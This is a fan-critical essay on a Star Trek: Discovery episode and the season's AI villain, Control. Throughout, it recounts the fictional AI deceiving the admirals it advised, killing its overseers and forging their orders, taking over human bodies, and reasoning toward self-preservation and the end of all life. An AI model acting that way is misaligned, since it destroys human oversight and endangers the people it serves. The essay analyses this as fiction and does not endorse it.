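# Star Trek: Discovery's "Through the Valley of Shadows" and the Control AI's takeover

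## Control and the story before this episode

"Through the Valley of Shadows" is the twelfth of fourteen episodes in the second season of the American science fiction series *Star Trek: Discovery*. TrekCore's *Through the Valley of Shadows* credits Bo Yeon Kim and Erika Lippoldt as writers and Douglas Aarniokoski as director. The streaming service CBS All Access released the episode on 4 April 2019. The season's villain is Control, an artificial intelligence that assesses threats for a secret agency and has turned on the people it served. When the episode opens, Control already has a human body and about half of the archive it needs to become fully conscious. It got both largely by deceiving the crew of the starship Discovery.

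The story takes place in 2257, about ten years before the original *Star Trek* series. Most of the characters belong to Starfleet, the fleet of the United Federation of Planets. Tessa Swehla's *A Primer for STAR TREK's Section 31 and its long, dark history* describes the Federation as an alliance of planets, including Earth, that acts for the common good. The Federation's war with the Klingon Empire has recently ended.

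Michael Burnham, the lead character, is a human officer who lost her parents in a Klingon attack as a child. Sarek, an ambassador from the planet Vulcan, and his human wife, Amanda, raised her. Their son Spock, whom viewers know from the original series, is estranged from Burnham when the season starts. Christopher Pike, captain of the Enterprise, has taken temporary command of Discovery. Saru, who serves under him, is a Kelpien, a species that lived for centuries in fear of predators on its own planet.

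The other three work for Section 31, Starfleet's secret intelligence agency. Leland captains one of its ships. Ash Tyler, the agency's liaison aboard Discovery, was a Klingon named Voq until surgeons gave him a human body and personality. Philippa Georgiou is a deposed empress from a parallel universe. Burnham rescued her in the first season because she is the exact double of Burnham's dead mentor.

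Pike came aboard because of the signals, seven red bursts spread across 30,000 light years, according to Ex Astris Scientia's *Star Trek Discovery (DIS) Season 2*. Spock had drawn them two months before they appeared. He had also drawn a winged figure, the Red Angel. Burnham glimpses it in the first episode, and it later turns out to be a time traveller in a mechanical suit. For half the season the crew treats the Red Angel as the main mystery and hardly thinks about Control.

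### What Control was for

Alex Kurtzman, who ran the series, described Control in TrekToday's *Control In Control* as a program that Section 31 designed to help with threat analysis. In the ninth episode, Starfleet admiral Katrina Cornwell says that every admiral consulted Control for recommendations but still relied on experience and judgment to decide, as Scott Snowden of Space.com relates in *The 'Star Trek: Discovery' Crew Tries to Infiltrate Section 31's HQ*. Superhero Database's *Control*, a fan-compiled entry, likewise says that admirals entered data and Control made recommendations, but people made the decisions. It adds that Section 31 sped the program up after the first battle of the Klingon war, hoping to prevent wars altogether.

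When the signals began, a Vulcan admiral named Patar lobbied Starfleet to hand all its decisions to Control, which would have removed the human check on the system. Patar was a logic extremist, part of a Vulcan movement that had targeted Spock's mixed family. Control did not need her proposal to pass. The admirals had come to depend on Control for information as well as advice, so it could mislead them without any formal power over them.

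### The Sphere data and the infected officer

In the fourth episode, Discovery receives the archive that Control wants. A living sphere the size of a small planet halts the ship, and the crew works out that it is dying and means no harm. It has spent its life collecting knowledge from all over the galaxy and wants that knowledge to survive. It transmits everything to Discovery's computer, releases the ship and explodes. The crew treats the Sphere data as a library, and two episodes later searches it for the history of Saru's home planet. The data also includes everything the Sphere had learned about artificial intelligence.

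Control gets its first hold on the ship in episode seven, "Light and Shadows". Pike and Tyler take a shuttle to a rift in time and launch a probe into it. The probe comes back almost at once, 500 years older and fitted with tentacles, and attacks them. According to Women at Warp's *Discovery Recap*, a piece of the probe drives itself into a console and starts reading the shuttle's database. Discovery's bridge screens are mirroring the shuttle's, and Lieutenant Commander Airiam, an officer with extensive cybernetic implants, is trying to block the intrusion. As the shuttle blows up, three red dots flash on the screens and then in her eyes, and nobody else notices. TrekCore's review of "Light and Shadows" also says that Airiam gave the probe a way in when she reached into the shuttle's system to stop it. The ship's computer had anti-virus software, as Jammer's Reviews' *Star Trek: Discovery*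 points out, but Airiam had no such protection.

The infection is a piece of Control from the future, and it gives the Control of 2257 an agent on the bridge with access to the Sphere data. After the attack, the crew begins to suspect the Red Angel instead, because it and the probe both come from the future. Tyler already thought the Red Angel was sinister.

The mechanism is a little shaky. A reader commenting under Keith R.A. DeCandido's review *Redshirts, Red Angels, and Red Herrings* (2019) objected that whoever sent the probe had to know in advance that someone like Airiam would be watching the screens, which makes the plot a causal loop.

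### Forged footage and a dead headquarters

By this time Spock is a fugitive, wanted for killing three people during his escape from a psychiatric unit. Burnham finds him on Vulcan and, on Sarek's advice, hands him to Section 31 for treatment. Georgiou warns her that the agency's memory extractor will destroy his mind, so Burnham breaks him out again. After recovering, Spock explains that the Red Angel showed him a future in which no conscious life remains. Discovery's crew takes the pair in, and the ship also becomes a fugitive. Someone aboard has also been sending encrypted messages, and the crew blames Tyler.

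Episode nine, "Project Daedalus", opens with Cornwell coming aboard in secret to question Spock. Her lie detector finds him truthful, but she also has video from the top of Starfleet of him committing the murders. She cannot check the video because Control has stopped accepting her codes. According to theLogBook's *Project Daedalus*, Control has stopped taking input from the admirals or giving them information. Cornwell blames Patar, who she believes is seizing power. The crew sets out for Section 31's headquarters, a former prison inside a minefield, to arrest Patar and reset Control.

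Almost every part of that explanation is wrong. Burnham, Airiam and the security officer Nhan board the station and find it dark and airless, with frozen bodies inside. One of the bodies is Patar's, although she had spoken to Discovery by video shortly before. According to *Section 31 Headquarters*, an article in the main *Star Trek* fan encyclopedia, Memory Alpha, Control had shut off life support and killed everyone on the station, then hidden the deaths for two weeks with holograms of Patar and the other leaders. Saru meanwhile examines the murder video and the recording of Patar's call and finds that Control fabricated both with holographic projections. *Star Trek: Discovery Explains Why Kirk and Picard Never Trust Holograms* (2019) notes that the images had fooled both Pike and Cornwell.

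Snowden thinks Patar had been dead for roughly as long as the signals had been appearing. Since the signals prompted her lobbying to put Control in charge, some of those pleas may have come from Control, using her likeness. The recaps neither confirm nor rule this out.

The murders and forgeries let Control issue orders under dead admirals' names. It had used these orders to keep Section 31 chasing Spock, one of the few people who knew what was coming. The expedition to headquarters also helped Control, because the crew was bringing Airiam, who was carrying the data.

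Airiam had prepared on the way to Section 31 headquarters. Her implants hold limited memory, so she moved her own memories out and copied in the Sphere's data on artificial intelligence. The mines battered Discovery until the copying finished, then stopped. While helping Ensign Sylvia Tilly decode the mysterious messages, Airiam had also kept making them start over, which suggests that she, not Tyler, had sent the messages. Only Nhan had found her behaviour odd.

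On the station, Airiam attacks Nhan and Burnham and begins the transfer to Control. Burnham traps Airiam in an airlock. Tilly talks to Airiam over the radio about their friendship and reaches the part of her that Control has not taken over. Airiam begs Burnham to open the outer door because she can no longer control her body. She tells Burnham that Control wanted her dead and that she must find Project Daedalus. Burnham cannot bring herself to open the door. Nhan, badly hurt, crawls to the controls and ejects Airiam into space.

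Sources disagree about whether Airiam was an android and whether she transmitted the Sphere's information. StarTrek.com's *RECAP: It's Time to Revisit Last Week's 'Discovery' Heartbreak* (2019) calls her an android, but DeCandido and Snowden both identify her as a human with implants, which DeCandido attributes to a shuttle accident that killed her husband. The StarTrek.com recap also reports that she transmitted the information, but according to Memory Alpha she only tried to. Part of it most likely got through, since TrekCore's review of "Perpetual Infinity", the eleventh episode, credits Control's growth to knowledge from the Sphere.

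### The failed purge

In episode ten, "The Red Angel", the crew think they have beaten Control. They clear the infection from Airiam's remains and purge Control from systems across Starfleet, and Discovery destroys the headquarters station. During this work, Tilly finds a file in Airiam's memory with a biological signature of the Red Angel that matches Burnham's.

Leland then comes aboard and explains the suit. Section 31 had built it twenty years earlier, in a race with the Klingons to master time travel. It was powered by a time crystal, a rare mineral stolen from Klingon space. Burnham's parents did the work, called Project Daedalus, under Leland. *Death Here Is Thy Sting* (2019), Tor.com's review of the episode, recounts that the Klingons attacked the family because of the project. Leland admits to Burnham that her parents' deaths were his fault.

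Spock has noticed that the Red Angel tends to appear when Burnham's life is in danger. The crew reasons that if Burnham is the Red Angel, her future self cannot let her die, so they decide to use her as bait. On the planet Essof IV, they expose her to air she cannot breathe. Her heart stops, and Spock holds the others off at gunpoint when they try to save her. The Red Angel then arrives and revives her. Burnham's mother, Gabrielle, whom everyone had thought dead for twenty years, climbs out of the Angel's suit.

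The second mistake was about where Control would come from. According to TheLogBook's *The Red Angel*, the future Control had been following the suit through the small wormholes that the suit opens in time, so Leland's ship was supposed to close the wormhole behind the Red Angel before Control could come through. But a copy of the present-day Control had survived the purge inside Leland's ship, and it attacked him through an eyepiece while the crew was watching the sky.

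### The lifeless future and the stolen data

"Perpetual Infinity", the eleventh episode, shows why Control wants Leland. StarTrek.com's *RECAP: Time is of the Essence* describes how Control appears to the captive Leland as Burnham, Pike and Saru in turn, and tells him that no one will question Starfleet's chain of command. Leland suits its purpose because he is used to living with several versions of the truth at once. Control then fills his body with nanobots, microscopic machines that move him and rebuild his tissue, making him a host body through which it acts and speaks. Through Leland, Control can meet people in person and use his ship, whereas through a hologram of an admiral it could only give orders over a screen.

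Control first uses Leland to deceive his own staff. In Show Snob's *Star Trek: Discovery* recap (2019), the possessed Leland suggests to Tyler and Georgiou that Control created the Red Angel as a deception. They set out to secure the Sphere data, unaware that Control sent them and believing they are protecting the data from it.

*How long until the universe wins?* (DeCandido, Reactor, 2019) gives the fullest account of what Gabrielle Burnham tells Pike on Essof IV. During the Klingon attack she put on the suit to jump back in time and prevent it. She landed 950 years in the future instead, and found Earth and the Federation's other founding worlds barren. She can visit the past, but she is always pulled back to that future. She has made more than 840 attempts to change history, and she steered the dying Sphere into Discovery's path, hoping that this crew would keep its archive safe. Every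 time, Control obtained the archive and life ended, though Control's reasons only emerge later in the story. A reader of the review doubted that she could know life had ended across the whole galaxy, since she cannot have visited every inhabited world. Her logs are better evidence that the extinction is linked to the Sphere data, because she repeatedly saw Control obtain the data and life end.

Gabrielle wants the archive deleted. Saru compares that to burning the Library of Alexandria, but Pike overrules him. The data then rearranges itself in the computer's memory so that nobody can erase it. The second plan is to load the data into the suit and send the suit to the far future without Gabrielle. She objects that if this goes wrong, nobody will be left to guard the data.

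Georgiou is already secretly diverting the transfer to Leland's ship when Gabrielle happens to describe Control in the same words Georgiou heard from Leland. Georgiou turns against Leland and enlists Tyler, who discovers that Control has taken over Leland's body and is stabbed for it. Georgiou stops the transfer, but Control goes down to the planet in Leland's body to restart it, fights her and Nhan's security team, and wrecks the suit. The containment field holding Gabrielle in the present is failing, and Burnham has to let her mother go.

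Control escapes with 54 percent of the Sphere data. The rest remains in Discovery's computer. The crew cannot delete it and can no longer send it away, because the fight destroyed the suit's time crystal, according to TV Obsessive's review of the twelfth episode. Tyler and Georgiou have fled to Discovery. The crew now knows that Control has taken over Leland, but it has lost the only person who had seen how the conflict ends, and she knew nothing about the seven signals. The fourth signal then appears over Boreth, the Klingon world from which Section 31 had stolen the crystal.

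## How Control takes over a ship and sets a trap

The signal over Boreth makes Tyler wonder whether an agent of Control from the future is producing the signals to lure Discovery, but Pike replies that nothing the crew found at the earlier signals fits that idea. Burnham no longer cares what the signals mean and wants to join Georgiou, who has gone after Leland. Pike and Saru refuse because the rest of the Sphere data is stuck in Discovery's computer. As DeCandido explains in *While I Look Around for My Possibility* (2019), they want to keep the ship as far from Leland as possible. Control has set a trap somewhere other than Boreth.

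### The late check-in and the lone survivor

Section 31's ships report in every hour. While Discovery orbits Boreth, Tyler gets an alert that one of them is ten minutes late. He thinks it may mean nothing. Burnham thinks any irregularity involving Leland is worth investigating, and she asks to take a shuttle so that the Sphere data stays safely on Discovery. Saru, who is in command while Pike visits the planet, surprises her by agreeing quickly, but he asks her not to let anger affect her judgment and orders Spock to go along.

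In the shuttle, Burnham tells Spock that she is enraged, and he answers that rage is the enemy of logic, an exchange that Doux Reviews' *Star Trek Discovery* (2019) quotes. Spock himself has lost faith in logic, and then in emotion. He now chooses to believe that the signals have a purpose, because otherwise nothing that has happened to the family makes sense. Burnham is not persuaded. Then the shuttle comes out of warp and a frozen corpse hits the front window.

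The ship's whole crew is floating in space. The ship is nearby, unpowered but undamaged, so the crew did not die in a battle. The shuttle's sensors find a single life sign, and Spock transports a man in a protective suit aboard. Burnham recognises him as Kamran Gant, the former tactical officer of the Shenzhou, where she was first officer before the Klingon war. He has since joined Section 31.

Gant says that his crew was following Starfleet's instructions for guarding against Control. He was trying to purge a suspicious piece of code when the computer locked everyone out and opened the ship to space. He got into a suit just before he lost consciousness. Burnham and Spock want to know why Control would kill a crew and then abandon the ship, and they need someone who knows Section 31's procedures to guide them through the ship. Gant is badly shaken and at first refuses to go back, but they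 persuade him by telling him that he could prevent more deaths.

Jammer's Reviews describes the ship as Leland's own. The other reviews treat it as a different ship, which makes more sense because Burnham hopes it will help her find him.

### The cage

On the bridge, Gant has only limited access to the computer. Spock suggests connecting to Discovery for help, but Gant objects that Control will kill them if it notices. Burnham proposes disguising the work as a routine diagnostic. Before they make any progress, the ship powers up and jumps to warp on a course none of them chose.

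A display shows that the computer runs nearly every system on board. Spock reasons that if they cannot destroy Control's program, they should isolate it, and Burnham works out how. They will build a large, uninfected startup system as a decoy, then restart the computer's core. As the core comes back on, Control should move into the decoy. They can then trap it there and run the ship themselves.

Gant points out that somebody has to hold the cage open from the computer control room during the restart. Spock volunteers, since he did similar work on Discovery when the crew was trying to delete the Sphere data. This leaves Burnham alone on the bridge with Gant to restart the core by hand.

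While they work, Burnham asks Gant how he joined Section 31. He tells her that the first battle of the war left him full of doubt, and that Control seemed to offer a way to guarantee a safer future. He still seems to believe this, which is odd because Control has just killed his crew. Burnham reaches for her phaser, the standard Starfleet energy weapon. Gant warns her that he can cross the room and break her hand before she draws the weapon. At about the same time, Spock's scan finds nanotechnology inside a living body on the bridge. He tries to warn her, but communications are down.

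The real Gant died with the rest of the crew. Control tells Burnham that it rebuilt his body as it had rebuilt Leland's, and that it lured her to the ship to do the same to her. It would then return to Discovery in her body and secure the rest of the Sphere data.

Spock tells Burnham over the intercom to finish the restart, which will lock Control out of the ship. She does it during a gunfight. But Control still has Gant's body. It knocks her down and brings a needle full of nanobots within inches of her eye. Spock arrives and tries the Vulcan nerve pinch, a grip on the neck that normally knocks a person out. Control remarks that this would work if Gant still had nerve endings. It breaks Spock's wrist and throws him across the room.

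Burnham shoots Gant repeatedly, but the nanobots keep repairing him. They then pour out of his body in a shape that Snowden compares to a mechanical snake, and move towards her while she fires at them with two phasers. Spock has realised that the nanobots contain ferromagnetic material, which responds strongly to magnets, as iron does. An electric current produces a magnetic field, so he calculates how much current to run through the metal floor to hold them still. The swarm stops just short of Burnham. Spock apologises for being slow, but DeCandido points out that he had only one working hand.

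Burnham then takes the ship out of warp rather than find out where Control was sending it. She has worked out that Control did all this to get her aboard.

### Why nobody noticed

Control uses nanobots to run both Gant's and Leland's bodies. Gant was already dead when Control took him over, but Leland was alive when it injected him, as Burnham would have been.

Control can use a host body like Gant's to board a shuttle or hold a needle, which it couldn't do with the hologram of Patar. A host is also harder to stop than Airiam was, because her mind survived and her friends could still reach it, while nothing of Gant is left to appeal to. But a host body is full of machinery that a scanner can detect and a magnet can hold.

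Spock confirms afterwards that his tricorder, the handheld scanner Starfleet crews carry, would have identified Gant earlier if Control had not blocked it. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because his scan from the control room did find the nanotechnology. Perhaps Control stopped hiding once it had Burnham alone, but nobody says so.

Without a reliable scan, Burnham and Spock had to judge Gant and his story. The story was plausible, since Control had murdered the staff of Section 31's headquarters by shutting off their life support. The A.V. Club's *Control closes in on an exciting Star Trek* says that Control used a former crewmate of Burnham's to get past her defences. Kneel Before Blog's *Star Trek: Discovery – Season 2 Episode 12* (2019) finds Gant far more convincing than the possessed Leland because he shows emotion. His guilt and regret, which Burnham shared, won her sympathy.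 His reluctance to return to the ship also made the visit look like Burnham and Spock's idea.

Burnham and Spock were still careless. TV Obsessive complains that neither of them suspects a setup, even though the only life sign among the bodies belongs to someone from Burnham's past. They had only recently learned that Control could pose as Leland. Burnham's anger may explain her haste, but Spock was there to be the cautious one.

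Back on Discovery, they report that Control no longer depends on Leland and can take over other people and entire ships undetected. The crew can no longer assume that Section 31 officers are in charge of a Section 31 ship, or that an officer who looks and sounds normal is alive.

### Does the trap make sense?

Several critics thought that the trap relied too much on luck. Den of Geek's *Star Trek: Discovery season 2 episode 12 review* asks why Control would count on anyone noticing that one ship was ten minutes late. It also questions how Discovery's crew knows such a secretive agency's check-in times, and whether Gant just waited in space until somebody came.

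These points have reasonable answers. Tyler is Section 31's liaison, and the alert reaches him over a secure channel. DeCandido notes that a Section 31 ship never fails to check in, so even a short delay would stand out. Control also knew Tyler well from his time working under the possessed Leland, and it could guess that he had fled to Discovery. It could wait as long as it liked because the man floating in the spacesuit was already dead.

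Fan Film Factor's *DISCOVERY's twelfth episode* raises a harder problem. Control could not have known that Burnham would come, because Starfleet has other ships that could have investigated, yet the survivor happens to be someone she recognises and trusts. Control explains this by saying that it can see every possible future and knew Spock would volunteer for the computer room.

That explanation fits badly with Spock's view that Control wanted Burnham because she is the one variable it cannot account for. If he is right, it is strange that the plan depends on predicting her, and that she does what Control expects until she is alone with Gant. The two claims are just about compatible if Control can predict her next few moves but not her effect on the whole conflict, though no one in the episode draws that distinction.

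The plan also needed less certainty than critics assume. Control gave up one crew, whose lives meant nothing to it, and if a different officer had turned up, it could have taken that officer instead. It may have waited to see who was in the shuttle before choosing which corpse to revive. This is a guess, and it wouldn't explain the coincidence that Gant was serving on that ship.

Jammer's Reviews doubts that Control needed a trick, and sees no good reason for it to want Burnham's identity in particular. Kneel Before Blog likewise argues that any member of Discovery's crew would have given Control the same access to the ship's computer. Fan Film Factor asks why Control did not kill Burnham and take over Spock, who could have gone back for the data just as easily.

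Control's stated reason for choosing Burnham, that she could return to Discovery and secure the data, does not explain why it chose her over Spock, who could have done the same. Spock's theory, that Burnham is the main threat to Control's plans, is a better explanation. If he is right, taking her body would remove that threat and get Control onto Discovery, whereas if it took Spock, it would still have to kill her. But the theory is based on little more than her family's connection to the Red Angel and Spock's feeling that the signals concern her, so the reviewers who complain that everything in the series has to revolve around Burnham have a point.

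The trick of separating Burnham and Spock is easier to defend. Gant was strong enough to beat Spock in a fight, but if he had attacked while sitting with them both in the shuttle, one might have warned Discovery while he dealt with the other. Burnham's body would then have been useless as a disguise. Control wasted the advantage by explaining itself to Burnham at length, and Jammer's Reviews lists the talkative killer among the episode's stock devices. The same review notes that nobody explains why the needle has to go into the eye.

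### Pike's bargain on Boreth

While Burnham and Spock are away, Pike tries to get a new time crystal. With one, the crew could return to its earlier plan of sending the Sphere data into the far future, beyond Control's reach. Tyler would be the natural person to go to Boreth, because his infant son with L'Rell, now Chancellor of the Klingon Empire, lives there. But the Klingons believe Tyler and the child are dead, and L'Rell's hold on power depends on that belief. She forbids Tyler to land, so Pike goes instead.

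The monks who guard the crystals do not answer to L'Rell and do not want to trade. Their leader, Tenavik, turns out to be Tyler's son. Time moves differently near the crystals, and the baby Tyler left there a few months ago is already a grown man. Tenavik lets Pike touch a crystal, but warns him that he will have to accept what it shows him.

Pike sees himself about ten years older, on a training ship with a radiation leak. He is getting cadets out of the engine room when a plate ruptures and the radiation burns him. Then he is standing in a dark corridor, and a wheelchair rolls towards him. The man in it is Pike, terribly scarred and unable to speak.

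Viewers of the original series had known about this accident since "The Menagerie" in 1966, where another officer describes it and Pike can answer questions only with beeps for yes and no. There, Spock takes him against his wishes to Talos IV, a planet whose inhabitants can give him the illusion of a healthy body. DeCandido thinks the new scene improves the old one. It gives Pike a reason to keep signalling no to Spock, since he accepted his injuries years before. A reader of Doux Reviews points out that the crystal does not show Pike the happier ending on Talos IV, so he makes his decision having seen only the worst part.

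Tenavik tells Pike that he can still walk away, but that if he takes the crystal, nothing will save him from this future. Pike reminds himself that a Starfleet captain believes in "service, sacrifice, compassion and love", and takes the crystal.

It is not obvious why taking a time crystal should make Pike's fate unavoidable, and The A.V. Club says viewers have to take it on faith. Jammer's Reviews asks why Pike couldn't make different choices later, such as staying off starships, and Den of Geek adds that he now has a time crystal he could use to change the future. Jammer guesses that Pike could avoid the accident but never will, because he will always put his duty first.

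*Strange New Worlds*, a later series about Pike's command of the Enterprise, returns to this question in the episode "A Quality of Mercy" (2022). Pike meets a boy he knows will be one of the cadets killed in the accident, and he starts writing letters to warn them all. An older Pike then arrives from a future in which the warnings worked, and uses a time crystal to make the younger Pike live through part of it. In that future, Pike is healthy and still commands the Enterprise, but his handling of a clash with the Romulans, another rival power, leads to a war, and Spock is terribly injured. Pike gives up on the letters after his older self tells him that Spock will die if Pike avoids the accident, and that the galaxy needs Spock.

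The later series is closer to Jammer's guess than to Tenavik's warning. Tenavik said there would be no escape, but in the series Pike could escape and decides not to because other people would suffer for it. This answers the critics well, though it came three years later and changes the rule they were objecting to.

### The fleet arrives

Pike returns with the crystal and tells nobody what he saw. The crystal is no immediate help because it is raw and unstable, and Discovery's engineers have yet to make it usable. Gabrielle Burnham had needed the energy of a supernova to power hers.

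About thirty Section 31 ships, nearly the agency's entire fleet, then appear around Discovery, all apparently under Control's command. StarTrek.com's *RECAP: Time for the Son of None* puts the number at more than two dozen. The crew cannot defeat so many ships and still cannot delete the Sphere data. Burnham says the only choice left is to destroy Discovery with the data on board.

Several reviewers had been waiting for someone to suggest this. Den of Geek argues that the crew could have thought of it at the start and skipped the rest of the episode. That is a little unfair, since the crew had hoped to save both the ship and the archive by sending the data away, and had no reason to think time was so short until the fleet arrived. A reader of Fan Film Factor asks why Discovery does not run. The ship's experimental engine, the spore drive, can take it almost anywhere in an instant, and the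 crew had used it to reach Boreth. The blog's author recalls the crew's explanation that Control would follow them, but replies that if Discovery jumped to a distant part of the galaxy, the Section 31 ships would not be a threat for another 200 years or so.

Pike agrees with Burnham. He sends a message asking the Enterprise to come at top speed and take on his crew, tells his officers to prepare the self-destruct sequence, and orders everyone to evacuate Discovery.

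## Why Control wants to end all life

Pike is prepared to blow up his own ship because he knows that Control will end all life if it gets the rest of the Sphere data. Until this episode, nobody knew why Control would do this. Gabrielle Burnham could report only that it took the data and life ended. Control gives its reasons on the bridge of the Section 31 ship, after Michael Burnham sees through its disguise as Gant.

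### The case Control makes

Control tells Burnham that Gant "expired" with his crew. She replies that they died, and that Control murdered them. Memory Alpha's summary of the episode gives the argument that follows in some detail. Control's claims come out in pieces, between Burnham's objections, but they add up to this:

- Control must uphold its core programming at all costs, just as Burnham must uphold hers.
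- The purpose of that programming is to protect life. (Burnham says this, and Control does not dispute it.)
- Protecting life requires eliminating it.
- Once Control has the Sphere data, it will be the purest form of conscious life in existence.
- Control sees every possible future, and they all end the same way. Neither Burnham nor her mother can change that.

When Control refers to Burnham's programming, it presumably means her duty as a Starfleet officer. But she doesn't always put that duty first, since she broke Spock out of Section 31's custody. Control hasn't kept to its own programming either. It was supposed to advise the admirals, but it killed them and gave orders in their names. So Control still pursues its purpose as it understands it, but ignores the limits that came with that purpose.

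Control was also probably never meant to protect life in general. Kurtzman describes it as a program for analysing threats, which must be threats to somebody, and Section 31 wanted to protect the Federation, from the Klingons among others. Burnham describes its purpose more generously, as protecting life. Control accepts her description, so it has to explain how it can protect life by ending it.

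Control answers that "to achieve one requires the other". Generals and doctors sometimes accept some deaths to prevent more, but that reasoning doesn't fit here because it depends on there being survivors, and Gabrielle found none in the future she visited.

The Sphere data supplies one explanation. If the archive makes Control fully conscious, then Control is alive, at least by its own account, and if it is the purest life there is, it may think its own life is the most worth protecting. Mark Oshiro (2021), in *Mark Watches ‘Discovery’*, reads the speech this way, so that Control's programming would require it to protect itself at all costs. Oshiro calls this a warped view of what the AI was for. This reading removes the contradiction between protecting life and ending it, but only by changing the meaning of "life" from living things in general, as Burnham uses the word, to Control alone.

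Control's reasoning still has gaps. It never explains what makes one conscious being purer than another, or why the purest should be the only one left. It is also not fully conscious yet, so it is killing people for the sake of something it hopes to become. A machine that cared only about itself could leave. The best reason for it to attack is that people might switch it off. At most, though, it was acting on a threat it expected, because it had killed everyone at Section 31's headquarters before Discovery's crew tried to purge it from Starfleet's systems.

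The claim about the future is the weakest part of Control's argument. If all life will end whatever anyone does, killing it protects nothing. If life ends because Control kills everyone, as it did after each of Gabrielle's attempts to prevent it, then Control is citing its own killing as proof that the end of life is unavoidable.

Control is also wrong about the next few minutes. It knew that Spock would volunteer for the computer room, but it doesn't foresee what he does next. With the needle in its hand, it tells Burnham that their fight can have only one outcome, and then Spock arrives and stops the nanobots. Perhaps Control can see how everything ends without seeing each step, but then it should not be so sure about the outcome of a fight.

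Control may not believe what it says. It tells Burnham that losing her mother again has destroyed her faith in her power to change the future, but it is about to overpower her and has a motive to discourage her. It has also lied to nearly everyone else this season. If it thought nobody could alter the outcome, it would have had no reason to set a trap for her. Oshiro takes the trap as good news because it means Burnham can still change the future.

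### Efficiency, war prevention or no motive

Kurtzman gives a different explanation in TrekToday's interview piece. He says that Control concludes from its analysis that organic life is inefficient, because humans and aliens never fully come together, and decides that the best way forward is to eliminate all of it. Control would not depend on anything that organic creatures need, and Kurtzman calls the change "an evolutionary step".

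This explanation fits the talk of a purest form of life, and it explains why Control does not settle for ruling people. But Control can only be efficient at some task, and its task is to find threats to people, which it cannot do once everyone is dead. In Kurtzman's account, Control also seems to have given up on protecting life, but when it talks to Burnham it still claims to be protecting it.

Den of Geek's reviewer is unsure why Control wants to kill everyone, but guesses from Gant's remarks that it has to do with preventing wars like the one against the Klingons. On this reading, Section 31 asked for a program that would prevent wars, and the program concluded that there can be no wars if there is nobody to fight them. Control's goal would then be misspecified, meaning that a machine can fulfil it in a way its makers did not intend.

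The guess fits what the season tells us about Control's history, since Section 31 sped up the program after the first battle of the war. Control would also be doing its job too literally rather than suddenly turning evil. But the guess does not explain why Control wants to be conscious, since a program could prevent wars without consciousness. Perhaps Control wants the archive only because it would make Control capable enough to finish the job. The evidence from Gant is also a little suspect, because Control was speaking through his body and trying to win Burnham's trust.

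Jammer's Reviews argues that Control is a dull villain because it has no plausible motive. That is harsh, given that Control states its motive in the episode under review. But it does so in only a few lines, just before a gunfight, and viewers have to supply most of the reasoning.

Den of Geek's guess best explains how Control could have gone wrong, and Oshiro's reading is closest to what Control says. Both can be right only if Control started out preventing wars and gradually came to see itself as the life it was guarding. The episode doesn't show that change, though it would make a good story.

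The writers' approach to Control may have something to do with this. TrekMovie's *‘Star Trek: Discovery’ Co-Showrunner Says Season 2 Finale Will Provide Answers* (2019) reports on an interview with Michelle Paradise, who co-wrote the finale and had just become co-showrunner. She acknowledged that science fiction had already told stories about an AI that does its own thing, and said the writers wanted a version that would be unique to their show, grow out of it and challenge its characters in a specific way. Her examples were Airiam's death and the growing danger to the heroes and the galaxy. She talked about making Control formidable but did not mention what it wants.

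Alan van Sprang, who plays Leland, had to perform Control without knowing much more. He told TrekToday that an AI's lines are "all facts" and that the actor has to deliver them straight.

### Infection or original purpose

Another possible explanation is that the Control of 2257 was harmless until a piece of its future self came back in the probe and corrupted it. WhatCulture's *10 Events That Changed Star Trek Forever* attributes Control's power to "nefarious AI programming from the 28th century", which matches the probe returning 500 years older. Dinh's StarTrek.com article, *A Who's Who Guide to Star Trek's Megalomaniacal AI*, also connects Control with artificial intelligence from the future.

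The order of events is a problem for this theory. Control had killed everyone at Section 31's headquarters before Airiam brought the infection there. Her encrypted messages might have passed something to Control earlier, but if Patar died as early as Snowden thinks, Control turned on its makers before the probe attacked.

The infection also cannot be the whole explanation, because the future Control is a later version of the same program. A reader commenting on Ryan Britt's *5 Reasons Star Trek: Discovery is Bringing Back the Borg* (2019) called it a paradox that Control travels back in time to help itself become conscious. If Control is murderous only because its future self was, nothing made it murderous in the first place. Its original purpose at least provides a possible origin for the motive.

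The episodes do not make clear when Control first turned hostile, or whether it wanted to become conscious before anything arrived from the future. They also do not explain why a library of the galaxy's knowledge, gathered by a creature that meant no harm, would help produce a machine that kills everyone.

### Is Control the first of the Borg?

Many viewers instead expected Control to turn into the Borg, the part-organic, part-machine villains who first appeared in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. The Borg share one mind and force captured members of other species to join it. SlashFilm's review of "Perpetual Infinity" treated that episode as a possible Borg origin story.

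Britt set out the evidence linking Control to the Borg on 1 April 2019, three days before "Through the Valley of Shadows". When Control captures Leland, it speaks of "our mission" and tells him that "struggle is pointless", which is close to the Borg's catchphrase, "Resistance is futile". Control's injection of Leland looks like the one the Borg use. Most Borg look human even though they come from a distant part of the galaxy, and a first victim like Leland would explain that. Both villains seek data and technology. A new series about Jean-Luc Picard, whom the Borg had once captured, was also coming.

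Van Sprang had the same idea when he first read the script, but he was guessing. ComicBook.com's *‘Star Trek: Discovery’ Star Comments on Control and Borg Comparisons* reports that the producers had told him nothing about where the story was going.

Britt also gave reasons to doubt the theory. The Borg already existed in the 14th century, so Control would have to go back hundreds of years and cross much of the galaxy. Discovery's spore drive and the season's time travel could make that possible, but Britt thought it would mean rewriting a lot of *Star Trek* history. Picard's crew also seems never to have heard of the Borg when it meets them in 2365. One of Britt's readers also pointed out that in the film *First Contact*, the Borg go back in time to conquer Earth before the Federation exists. If a Federation AI had created them, they would be preventing their own creation.

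Another reader objected that the Borg absorb other species to survive, while Control wants to destroy them. This seems a better objection than any based on dates, and Control's speech to Burnham supports it. Control uses Gant's body as a disguise, and its nanobots abandon him as soon as he stops being useful, whereas the Borg would have kept him.

*Star Trek* novels and games have their own versions. Snowden notes that David Mack's novel *Lost Souls* (2008) traces the Borg to the survivors of a lost alien city. Memory Beta, a wiki for licensed works outside the main continuity, has an entry on an alternate reality in which Control and the Borg merged.

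### Older machines and Mack's novel

The original series has closer parallels to Control. In an earlier article on *Star Trek*'s holograms, Britt lists ten episodes from that series about coldly logical computers that mislead people, though he is less sure about two of them. He finds the plots of "The Return of the Archons" and "Project Daedalus" very similar, because a computer called Landru rules a planet through the projected image of a man, much as Control used Patar's image.

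Dinh explains that a scientist named Landru built the computer of the same name 6,000 years earlier to guide his people towards peace. He gave it his knowledge but could not give it his wisdom, and it ended up suppressing independent thought. The computer is a good example of a misspecified goal, but its people are still alive because its goal is for them to live peacefully.

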